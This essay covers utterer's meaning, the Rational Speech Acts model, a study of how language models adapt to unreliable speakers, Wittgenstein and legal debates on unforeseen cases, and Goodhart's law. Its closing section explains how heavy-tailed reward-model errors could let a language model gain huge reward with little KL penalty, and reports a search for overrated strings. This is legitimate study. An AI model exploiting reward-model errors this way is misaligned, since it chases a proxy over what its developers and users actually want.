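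Noam Chomsky thought this got things backwards. He pointed out that he could speak or write with no intention of getting a hearer to recognise anything, and his words would still have their strict meaning. He also thought that Grice, in revising his definitions, relied more and more on unstated rules and conventions, which reintroduced literal meaning.

Suppes (1986), in *The Primacy of Utterer's Meaning*, defends Grice. He has several arguments, and they aren't equally good.

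The best one concerns how language began. Suppes finds it hard even to imagine an account in which literal meanings came first and speakers later derived their own meanings from them. Language must have started when a few individuals tried to communicate. Their efforts had little stable meaning at first, and only after a long time could a community abstract a literal meaning from what its members tended to mean.

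Suppes also denies that speakers of a language share one complete set of rules. He thinks their rules are similar enough for them to understand each other, and that they keep making new ones. He suspects that a grammar written from every other sentence in Dickens's novels would fail to cover the sentences in between. Two of his students wrote dissertations on the language of mathematics textbooks for ten-year-olds, and even there the grammars were far from complete. He also argues that speakers can't all be producing speech by the same rules, because we easily recognise individuals by their voices. This last argument shows less than he claims, because the servant can tell the housekeeper's voice from the cook's and still take "fetch some soupmeat" from either of them as the same request.

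On the private writer, Suppes replies that Chomsky's notion of intention is too superficial. It would be odd, he argues, for someone to say that their research notes had a strict meaning but weren't supposed to communicate anything. For Suppes, communication is the primary act, and meaning is one aspect of it.

He is probably right about the order in which these things arose, but a hearer today encounters them in the opposite order. A new servant already knows what "soupmeat" means when he meets the housekeeper, and he uses that knowledge to work out what she means.

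### From words to meaning by Bayes' rule

Grice's reasoning has a mathematical counterpart, which starts from Bayes' rule. The rule tells us how far to believe a hypothesis after we have seen some evidence. For a hearer, the hypotheses are the things the speaker might mean and the evidence is her words:

*P*(meaning | words) = *P*(words | meaning) × *P*(meaning) ÷ *P*(words)

The left side is the probability that she means a certain thing, given what she said. The hearer finds it by multiplying the probability that she would use those words if she meant that by how likely that meaning was before she spoke. Dividing by the overall probability of the words makes the probabilities of all the possible meanings add up to one.

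The hard part is knowing how likely she was to choose those words. The Rational Speech Acts model, which Noah Goodman and Michael Frank set out in a 2016 paper, answers this by imagining how she chose them. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, describe it as Bayesian inference about how the partner produced her words, on top of their literal definitions. In a simple version, with *w* for the words and *m* for a possible meaning, it has three steps:

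1. A **literal listener** *L*₀ knows only what the words conventionally mean. He divides his belief equally among the meanings they allow.
2. A **speaker** *S* chooses words that will inform this listener. The probability that she picks *w* to convey *m* is *L*₀(*m* | *w*), divided by the total of the same quantity for all the phrases she could have used.
3. A **pragmatic listener** *L*₁ assumes that the speaker chose her words in this way, and applies Bayes' rule: *L*₁(*m* | *w*) is proportional to *S*(*w* | *m*) × *P*(*m*).

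Suppose a dozen eggs are on the counter, and the housekeeper says "Bring me some of the eggs". She may want only some of them or all twelve. To keep the example simple, suppose also that she could have said only "some of the eggs" or "all the eggs".

When the literal listener hears "some", he gives each meaning a probability of 1/2. The word fits both, since a servant who brings all twelve has also brought some. If the listener heard "all", he would be certain that she wanted all.

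If the speaker wants part of the dozen, saying "all" would give the literal listener no chance of getting it right, so she always says "some". If she wants all of it, "some" gives him a 1/2 chance and "all" gives him a chance of 1. She chooses each word in proportion to his chance of getting it right, so she says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.

When the pragmatic listener hears "some", he works out how likely each meaning is. If both meanings were equally likely before she spoke, "part" gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and "all" gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 2/3 gives 3/4 for "part" and 1/4 for "all". The literal listener couldn't choose between the two, but the pragmatic listener draws the usual inference that she doesn't want all the eggs, because she could have said "all" and didn't.

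In this model, a change in what the speaker usually wants can cancel the inference. On baking day, she wants the whole dozen nine times out of ten. If the first two steps stay the same, "part" gets 1 × 1/10 and "all" gets 1/3 × 9/10, so "all" is three times as likely. The inference also disappears if the speaker is careless and says "some" whatever she wants, because the servant then learns nothing from her choice of words and his odds stay at 50:50.

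The model gives degrees of belief, whereas Grice's version gives a conclusion, so the model better suits hearers who are often only fairly sure what a speaker means. But somebody has to list the possible meanings and phrases in advance, which is easy for eggs but hopeless for all eight of Lieber's points about the soup meat. The model also starts from literal meanings without explaining them, so it can't settle the argument between Suppes and Chomsky.

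### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

Bila and colleagues tested what happens when a speaker's habits make the usual inference wrong. In their building game, a builder receives written instructions for stacking coloured blocks on a grid, and some instructions leave out a colour or a number. In one, the builder is told to stack three blue blocks and then "two blocks" to their left. Unless told otherwise, people assume the two blocks should also be blue.

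Two invented speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give the builder 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete and 12 leave something out. The usual inference from context correctly fills all 12 of Pia's gaps but only 4 of Lisa's. After building each structure, the builder finds out what the speaker wanted.

In the first experiment, builders rated from 1 to 4 how sure they were that they had built the right thing. The researchers ran 30 sessions for each of three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared them with human participants from a separate study. When the instructions were complete, the models were right more than 95% of the time and rated their confidence high whoever was speaking, so they didn't treat Lisa as unreliable about everything.

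When Lisa left something out, however, people became clearly less sure. GPT-5.1's average rating was also lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points, while Gemini's was about 0.3 points lower and Claude's only 0.1. GPT-5.1 made the usual inference 98% of the time with Pia but 79% with Lisa. Gemini's rate fell from 88.8% to 70%, and the effect partly persisted when Pia took over from Lisa, which was not typical of people. Claude's rate stayed at 92.4% throughout.

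Dropping the inference may not have been an improvement. People could tell from Lisa's habits that "the same colour as before" was probably wrong, but not which other colour was right. With several to choose from, a random guess is likely to be less accurate than the usual inference. Some people kept making that inference with less confidence, while others started guessing.

The second experiment let builders ask questions, which is the sensible thing to do with Lisa. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The answers were always right. Under this scoring, a builder should ask whenever the chance of guessing correctly is below 3/4. That means never asking Pia and, once Lisa's habits are clear, always asking Lisa about a gap.

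None of the models did this. The table shows the results for a session of 40 instructions. The points, and the figures for the three strategies at the bottom, are calculated from the scoring rules, assuming those strategies involve no building mistakes.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
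| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never ask, always make the usual inference | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Ask about every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Ask only Lisa about gaps | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 had adapted best when it only had to rate its confidence, but it almost never asked a question. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, including Pia's, and lost so many points for its questions that it finished behind GPT-5.1 despite building more structures correctly. All three models would have scored higher if they had always made the usual inference and never asked a question. The figures are rough, since the reported number of questions implies only four sessions per model.

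After the confidence experiment, the models also compared the two speakers. They correctly classified Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but incorrectly classified Lisa's as leaving out more information. They detected a problem with Lisa's instructions but attributed it to how much she said. The speakers actually differed in whether a builder could rely on the usual inference.

Grice's presumption is that speakers intend what people normally convey by their words, unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Eight failures out of twelve are a good reason, which suggests that a builder should have learned not to presume this about what Lisa leaves out. The failures give no reason to drop the presumption for what she does say, or for other speakers.

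People distinguished between the two speakers somewhat better than the models did. In the study that supplied the human data, half of the participants (40 people) typed at least one question, although nobody answered their questions. These participants asked questions on 37.1% of trials with Lisa, whose omissions they couldn't fill in for themselves, and on 27.5% of trials with Pia. The comparison with the models is loose because people neither lost points nor gained anything by asking.

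## What was meant in cases the speaker never considered

Literal Lisa left colours out of her instructions, but she always had one in mind, so there was a right answer for the builder to find. Often the speaker hasn't thought about the missing detail at all. In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone tells him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

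It seems obvious that a speaker need not have thought of a case to have meant to exclude it. Suppose a father asks a babysitter to teach his children a game, and the babysitter teaches them dice. He can truthfully say he didn't mean dice, even if he hasn't thought about dice for years. He hadn't thought about hide-and-seek either, but if the babysitter had taught them that, he couldn't truthfully say he hadn't meant it. The difference can't come from a thought he had at the time, because he thought of neither game.

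A dice game is a game by anybody's standard, even though Wittgenstein thinks that games share no single feature, only overlapping resemblances like those within a family, and that nobody has drawn a boundary around them. The order's literal content therefore includes dice games, so whatever excludes them must be part of the speaker's meaning.

### Why it is true that he didn't mean dice

One answer is that the father was already disposed to object, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. He would have protested if he had seen his children throwing dice for money. This explains how his remark can be true of the past even though he never had the thought. But he would also object to some things he did mean. If he comes home with a headache and finds the children shrieking over snakes and ladders, he will tell them to stop, even though that is the kind of game he asked for. Saul Kripke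 made a similar objection about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Some people are disposed to forget to carry when they add, but they still mean addition by "plus".

Another answer is counterfactual. If the babysitter had asked him at the time, he would have said no to dice. Wittgenstein similarly says that a teacher who claims to have known all along that her pupil should write 1002 after 1000 means roughly that she would have given that answer if asked. He compares this to saying that you would have jumped in after a man if he had fallen into the water.

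This deals with the headache, because the imaginary question comes before it. But the father's answer may depend on how she words the question. He would refuse if she asked, "Shall I teach them to gamble?" but might agree if she offered to teach them a dice game for matchsticks that would help with their sums.

He might also give an answer that has nothing to do with what he meant. If she had asked, "Or shall I give them their bath?", he would have accepted gladly, but he didn't mean a bath when he said "game". The housekeeper would have called off the beef if someone had told her that her guests were fasting, even though beef was what she meant. To get the right sort of answer, the babysitter would have to ask whether dice would count as what he was requesting, which is just asking what he means. So the counterfactual is good evidence of his meaning but can't explain what his meaning consists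 in.

Wittgenstein puts more weight on shared practice. He says a teacher can correctly claim "I meant you to do this here" about a case she never thought of, because meaning something isn't the same as thinking of it. We judge her claim partly by whether she has mastered the technique and taught it in the usual way. The corresponding facts about the father are that people like him often ask babysitters to show their children a game, that babysitters don't respond by teaching the children to gamble, and that he was using the phrase as those people do.

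Practice also explains why he can't exclude games arbitrarily after the fact. If he hates draughts and says, after the babysitter teaches it, that he didn't mean that sort of game, she can fairly reply that he should have told her. She could say the same about dice if the family were bookmakers who played dice with their toddlers.

The weakness of this answer is that practices have gaps. There is probably no custom about babysitters and dice games for matchsticks, and the answer we imagine the father giving can't fill the gap if it changes with the wording of the question. In that case, it seems best to say that he meant nothing either way. He can decide now, but he shouldn't claim that his decision is what he meant all along.

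### The pupil who adds two

A deeper worry is that a practice consists of what people have done so far, which fits many ways of continuing it.

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue number series. His teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1000. She now asks him to go on adding 2 beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she protests, he says he went on in the same way. Compare two rules for getting from a number *n* to the next one:

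- **Hers:** *n* + 2, whatever *n* is.
- **His:** *n* + 2 below 1000, *n* + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, *n* + 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on.

The two rules agree on every example the pupil has seen. The teacher can't settle the matter by saying she meant 1002 to follow 1000, since she probably never thought of that step. Even if she did, she didn't think of every other step, such as 1868 following 1866. She could say she meant him to write "the next but one" every time, but he could understand that phrase in his own way too. Wittgenstein says that any interpretation she adds "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

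This leads to a paradox. If any action can be interpreted as following the rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, and then it makes no sense to talk of following the rule. Wittgenstein blames the assumption that we must always interpret a rule before we can follow it. People follow a signpost because they have learned to react to it in a certain way and because using signposts is an established custom. Kripke took this to mean that no fact about the teacher alone determines which rule she means, so an account of what she means has to rely on agreement with other people. Many other readers think Wittgenstein was rejecting the paradox rather than accepting it.

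On either reading, an instruction doesn't have to rule out every possible misunderstanding. Wittgenstein says an explanation only has to prevent the ones that would otherwise happen. This is a good answer to Lieber's pedant, who could have asked for food without defining it. But it makes an instruction's success depend on the hearer. The pupil misunderstands sincerely, and Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. A teacher might not discover the misunderstanding until the pupil reached 1000.

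### The absent legislator

Lawyers have argued about unforeseen cases for longer than anyone else, because people keep having to apply laws whose makers are dead or out of reach. Aristotle gave the counterfactual answer in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10). His argument goes like this:

1. A law has to speak in general terms.
2. In some matters, no general statement comes out right every time.
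3. The legislator therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. This is nobody's mistake, because the trouble lies in the variety of human affairs.
4. When an exception turns up, a judge should decide as the legislator would have done if he had been there, and would have written into the law if he had known.

Aristotle calls this correction equity. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. In an example from his *Rhetoric*, a law forbids wounding with iron, and a man wearing an iron ring hits someone. The man is guilty by the letter of the law, but Aristotle thinks he deserves equity.

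The ring is an easy case, since a legislator who mentioned iron was presumably thinking of weapons. In harder cases, Aristotle's test has the same difficulty as the father's imaginary answer. If the legislator were present, he might answer out of pity for the defendant or because he had come to regret the law, and his answer would not show what he had meant by it. A modern legislature also has hundreds of members, who might give different answers.

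Sometimes a legislature can later address a question that its statute left open. *Legislative Intent and Agency* describes a dispute over Australia's Migration Act of 1958, which contained a code of fair procedure for visa applications. The government argued that the code replaced the common law rules of fairness. In *Miah* (2001), the High Court found too little evidence that anyone had intended this. Parliament then amended the Act, and the minister explained that the aim was to make the code exhaustive. The amendment told the courts how to decide future cases, but it is weak evidence of what was meant by the earlier Act, because a legislature can change its mind or decide a question it had never considered.

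### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller had the best-known modern argument about unforeseen cases in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, over an imaginary rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart said that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought judges have to use discretion in the penumbra but can apply the rule to an ordinary car without asking what the rule is for.

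Fuller asked what Hart would say about some patriots who wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is as much a vehicle as any car, but Fuller thought the rule against vehicles plainly didn't cover it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida explain in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) that the rule's likely purpose is to keep visitors safe, and a truck on a pedestal won't run anyone over.

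Another of Fuller's examples is a rule that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The rule was made for the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

Hart's side can reply that the truck does break the rule, but that the authorities should make an exception for it. Struchiner and colleagues point out that someone can consistently think an action breaks a rule and shouldn't be punished. This is a fair reply about what rules are, but it doesn't help the park keeper much, because he still has to think about the rule's purpose to decide whether to let the truck in.

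Hart made a better point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The people who banned vehicles from the park were thinking of cars, and they had decided that peace in the park mattered more than the convenience of drivers. They had not decided whether it also mattered more than the pleasure of children with electric toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, someone has to make that choice, and the choice makes the aim of the rule more definite. If this is right, Aristotle's question about what the legislator would have said sometimes has no answer. Hart can be right about the toy car and Fuller about the truck, because nobody has to weigh anything new to see that a parked truck is safe.

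Fuller's approach can be applied to cases the rule-makers never considered, because it doesn't depend on what they had in mind. According to Struchiner and colleagues, he thought that finding the purpose of a rule always involves judging what it ought to achieve. But readers may disagree about that, and the rule was supposed to settle their disagreement.

### The cases for text and for purpose

Textualists centre their argument on this drawback. A rule bans a type of action, such as driving after drinking, because it often leads to a bad result. The rule will get some cases wrong, because some people drive safely after drinking and others drive dangerously when sober. Struchiner and colleagues collect several reasons for sticking to the text anyway, many of them from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Following the text takes less time and effort than working out the best result in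 each case. It may also produce fewer mistakes overall, because judges who look for the best result will often get it wrong.

Disagreement is an even stronger reason for judges to keep to the text. Members of a legislature often want different outcomes and can agree only on the wording. A judge who extends that wording to serve a purpose may give one side what it failed to win in the vote. A clear text also lets citizens who disagree about right and wrong plan their lives around it. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin say that even angels would need definite rules if they weren't all-knowing.

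There is also a democratic argument. In *Progressive Textualism*, Tobia and colleagues (2022) quote US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who describes textualists as "agents of the people" who read a law as an ordinary English speaker would.

Some of these advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. Tobia and colleagues note that a general commitment to the text doesn't make judges agree. *Standard Textualism*, which reviews every divided decision on a statute in the Supreme Court's 2020 to 2022 terms, argues that modern textualism usually produces loose standards tied to the facts of the case, because ordinary language is loose. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) reports five studies in which 4,365 participants paid close attention to genre and often gave words in a law a technical legal meaning rather than the everyday one.

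Text is still a useful guide. Martinez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people about the words at issue in 180 disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. That is a lot of agreement for wording that had been disputed in court.

Purposivists can reply that a text is predictable only in the cases its drafters considered, since they chose their words to fit those cases. In a case they didn't consider, such as an iron ring or a truck on a pedestal, a reader who follows the words isn't deferring to anyone's decision, because nobody made one. Even if all readers agree on what the words require, the result may be one that no member of the legislature wanted. On this view, asking about the purpose is more obedient than following the words, as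 it was for the servant who found that the butcher had no beef.

The US Supreme Court took this course in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). An Act of 1885 made it illegal to bring foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A church in New York had hired an English clergyman as its rector. The Court accepted that the wording of the Act covered this contract, but held that Congress had only wanted to stop the supply of cheap unskilled labour, so the church had not broken the law.

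### How general is the purpose?

The same case shows what textualists most dislike about purposes. A purpose can be described more or less generally, and the description may decide the result, so a judge can choose the one that gives the result he wants, perhaps without noticing. If the Act was meant to keep out cheap unskilled labour, it didn't apply to the rector, but if it was meant to protect American workers from recruits hired abroad, it did, because American clergymen wanted jobs too. If it was meant to make the country prosperous, the judge could decide either way. Similarly, a truck on a pedestal in the park is harmless if the rule is about safety, but if the rule is about keeping the park pleasant, we have to consider the neighbours who think the truck is an eyesore.

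The best reply is that some descriptions of a rule's purpose explain the rule better than others. A purpose should account for the rule's wording, including its exceptions, and for the cases that everyone agrees about. "Making the park pleasant" is too general, since it would justify banning anything unpleasant, not just vehicles. The American postmaster-general's appeal to the people's convenience fails for the same reason. If several descriptions pass this test and all lead to the same verdict, nobody has to choose between them.

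The rector's case shows that this is a real constraint, because there it counts against the Court. The Act made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which Congress would hardly have needed if the Act applied only to unskilled labour. But a Senate committee had reported that it expected courts to read the words as covering only manual work. So the test narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. Textualists face a similar choice, though. Fuller's truck is a vehicle if the word means something built for transport, but perhaps not if it means something people use for transport.

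### What people count as breaking a rule

Hart and Fuller both relied on what seemed obvious to them. Struchiner and colleagues ran four studies to test what seems obvious to other people, using volunteers they recruited through social media.

In the first study, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who bans dogs after one runs around barking. His stated purpose is to keep customers from disturbing each other with their animals. Each participant judged four of eight cases, rating from 1 to 7 whether the thing in each case was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

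| Brought into the restaurant | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? | Said the rule was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a pig costume | 5.80 | 4.72 | 98% |
| Badly behaved dog | 6.31 | 4.94 | 96% |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 6.10 | 2.58 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.45 | 2.52 | 48% |
| Stuffed dead dog | 4.99 | 3.09 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.34 | 4.62 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.71 | 3.84 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.40 | 2.18 | 7% |

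Both ratings predicted the verdicts, and being a dog mattered more than being a nuisance. The guide dog scored almost the same as the quiet dog on both ratings, but only about half as many people thought it broke the rule. Neither the text nor the stated purpose explains that difference. The study didn't include a question about the reason, but participants may have assumed that the owner would have made an exception if he had thought of it, or they may have known that restaurants usually make one.

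The second study used four rules and 200 people, about half of them with legal training. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floor clean. Wearing brand-new shoes indoors breaks the text of this rule but not its purpose, and walking in with muddy bare feet does the opposite. Across the rules, the estimated chance of a "yes" was 62% when an action broke only the text and 22% when it broke only the purpose. Legal training made little difference. The pattern did not hold for the rule about vehicles in the park, apparently because participants didn't think the toy car in the story was a vehicle.

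The third study was less favourable to Hart. It gave 175 people 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting at the wheel. This time, separate groups judged whether the person had broken the rule, whether he had done what its text described and whether he deserved blame. Verdicts on whether the rule was broken correlated about as strongly with judgments of blame (0.61) as with judgments about the text (0.55).

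The last study, with 364 people, tried to find out why the results differed. It returned to clear cases and asked only some participants whether the person deserved blame. On a scale from 1 to 7, these were the average levels of agreement that the person had broken the rule:

| | Broke only the text | Broke only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

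People favoured the text only when they had a separate place to say whether anyone had done wrong. One explanation is that the ordinary idea of a rule includes both its text and its purpose. Another is that it includes only the text, but people don't like accusing someone harmless of breaking a rule. Struchiner and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. The researchers also told participants the purpose, so the studies provide little evidence about how people work out a purpose for themselves.

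Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found a stronger preference for the text in a larger project, which had 5,794 participants and included a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing drivers if a breathalyser detects any alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash violates the law's text but not its purpose, and a driver who has taken ecstasy does the reverse. Most people went by the text. The size of the preference varied a lot between countries, because moral judgments influenced the verdicts more in some than in others. Legal experts ignored their moral judgments more than other people did, whereas training hardly mattered in the earlier, smaller studies.

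People seem to read rules more literally when they have time to think. In six studies with 2,541 participants, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues found that people's moral views of a rule and of the person it was applied to could lead them away from the literal reading, more so under time pressure.

Hannikainen and colleagues also tested one reason people might prefer the text. Pairs of participants played a game that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict without communicating, which made them stick more closely to the literal meaning. Each player could guess that the other would see what the words covered, but not that the other would share their moral views.

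This is good evidence for the textualist argument about coordination, but it also suggests that the argument is weaker when the speaker and listener know each other. Drivers, police officers and judges who have never met need to reach the same verdict on the mouthwash, while the babysitter only has to agree with the father, whom she knows. If she teaches his children to gamble, the fact that thousands of strangers would have called it a game will not be much of a defence.

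## The stated aim as a proxy: Goodhart's law

The babysitter has one evening to fill and only a few games to choose from, so the vagueness of "show the children a game" does little harm. Suppose the father offers her a pound for every new game his children learn. She might teach them thirty versions of snap. His request is no vaguer than before, but she is now working hard to increase the number of games they learn, which was never quite what he wanted.

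A number like this is a proxy, a stated target or measure that stands in for what someone wants. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that proxies stop working when people aim at them, though the original claim was narrower.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central banking blog, reprints a first-person account of this, evidently by the British economist Charles Goodhart. He would have expected some trouble after the oil shock and the jump in inflation, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

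At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that this fitted "Goodhart's Law", according to which any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation. Economists already had a more serious version, the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when the authorities change their methods of control. Goodhart thought his law was a little more general, because the authorities also like to show that they have met their targets. They may change their own behaviour to do so, or overlook others manipulating the figures.

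Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar claim about social statistics. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that he and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, and that Campbell was first. Campbell argued that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort what it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to how much struggling pupils' test scores rose taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. In another, police departments under pressure to solve more crimes gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to old burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

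The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which is a poorer measure of a student once everybody expects students to get one.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make similar but different claims. Goodhart says only that an observed relationship between two quantities tends to collapse. Campbell adds that the activity being measured gets worse. In Texarkana, the scores became misleading and the pupils also got bad lessons. Strathern leaves out both the statistics and the words "tend to", which makes her version the easiest to remember and the easiest to refute. One counterexample is a runner who trains for a faster mile and can still use her mile time to judge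 how fit she is.

### Four ways to empty the queue

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. A single instruction can fail in all four. For example, a software company's support manager wants customers' problems fixed quickly, so she tells her staff to cut the number of tickets left open for more than a day. A ticket is the record of a customer's problem, and it stays open until someone marks it as solved.

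Suppose she first looks for the team with the fewest old tickets, so that the others can copy it. A team can have few old tickets because it is good at the job or because it had an easy week. The team with the fewest has probably benefited from both, so it will usually look a bit worse next month, although nobody has done anything wrong. This is the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant think is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

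The extremal variant appears when she looks beyond the range in which anyone has checked the relationship. Among teams with between 20 and 200 old tickets, a shorter queue has always gone with happier customers. But she may have assumed the relationship is linear when it isn't. Some problems take three days to diagnose, so a team with five old tickets may be guessing at the answers. The relationship can also change altogether at some point. A team may have no old tickets because its contact form is broken.

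In the causal variant, the manager changes something herself, and her action breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Normally, a customer clicks "solved" once the problem has gone away, which closes the ticket. If she has the software click the button after 23 hours, tickets will close even when the problems remain. She could also edit the monthly report directly. Even a good intervention can have this effect. If she gives every team the same training, customers benefit, but the remaining differences in queue length become a less reliable guide to which team is best. Manheim and Garrabrant note that all of this can happen even if she understands perfectly how the system works.

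The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. If she offers a bonus for short queues, staff may close each ticket just before the day is up and ask the customer to open another. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them. Even without a bonus, a salesman who knows that she will buy whichever helpdesk program shows the fewest old tickets can offer her one that leaves the night hours out of a ticket's age.

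These variants need different remedies. Keeping the measure secret might stop the staff and the salesman from exploiting it, but it doesn't help with the broken contact form. If she only compares teams without interfering, she avoids the causal variant but still picks the lucky team.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* responds to Garrabrant's earlier post, which grew into his paper with Manheim. It objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that the regressional variant doesn't feel like anything the original law was about. The complaint about regression seems fair, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relationship between the proxy and the goal, and that relationship doesn't collapse in the simplest regressional case.

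### Why the best score disappoints

A team's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is how good the team really is and *X* is its luck. We measure all three relative to the average team, so their means are zero. We also assume that quality and luck are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). The manager sees a team with a score of *u* and wants to know how good to expect it to be.

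1. Look for a number *b* that makes *V* − *bU* uncorrelated with *U*. This is the part of a team's quality that *b* times its score fails to capture.
2. The covariance of *V* with *U* is var(*V*), because luck has nothing to do with quality. The covariance of *bU* with *U* is *b* × (var(*V*) + var(*X*)). The two cancel when *b* = var(*V*) ÷ (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).
3. Since *V* and *U* are jointly normal, "uncorrelated" here implies "independent". So *V* − *bU* averages zero whatever the score is.
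4. The expected *V*, given that *U* = *u*, is therefore *u* × var(*V*) ÷ (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

If quality and luck vary equally, the fraction is 1/2, so a team with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. The other 2 points are, on average, luck. If both variances are 1, only about one team in 430 scores 4 or higher.

The manager will be disappointed if she expected a 4, but she should still prefer this team to one that scored 3, whose expected quality is 1.5. A higher score always means a better team on average, so *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the normal case only a very weak form of the law.

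The discount does matter when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the team that scored 3 has a much longer record, so luck varies only a quarter as much as quality. Its expected quality is 3 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, and she should copy it rather than the team that scored 4.

### Errors with heavy tails

This changes if the score occasionally contains a very large error. Suppose that for one team in ten thousand, a software fault adds 10 to the score. A score of 4 still indicates a quality of about 2, since merit and luck explain it far better than the fault does. But a team without the fault would reach 10 less than once in a trillion times, so a team that scores 10 almost certainly has the fault. Subtracting the extra 10 points leaves a score of zero, which indicates an average team, so the manager would have done better to choose the team that scored 4.

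A single fault of fixed size is a simplified case of the general problem. Faults can be of any size, and if their sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a fault larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Huge faults are then not much rarer than large ones, so even an extremely high score may be more likely to come from a fault than from merit.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about the average true value of the options whose score exceeds some threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value.

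- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, that average falls back towards the average of *all* the options as the threshold rises. Choosing the top scores ends up no better than choosing at random.
- If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal one does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

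*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* describes a worse case, in which the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scores, a higher score then goes with a *lower* true value.

Kwa and colleagues were interested in language models. Developers often collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the original and trained versions assign to each output.

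This penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before 999 times in 1,000 and once produce a text that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward would go up by 1,000 points. The penalty would stay small because heavy tails imply that the original model already had a reasonable chance of producing such a text. So a model can have an arbitrarily high reward and almost no penalty while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find such a model.

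They also looked for heavy tails in the scores two open reward models gave to 30,000 random strings and to 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that one of the reward models would badly overrate. A language model that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a large increase in KL divergence.

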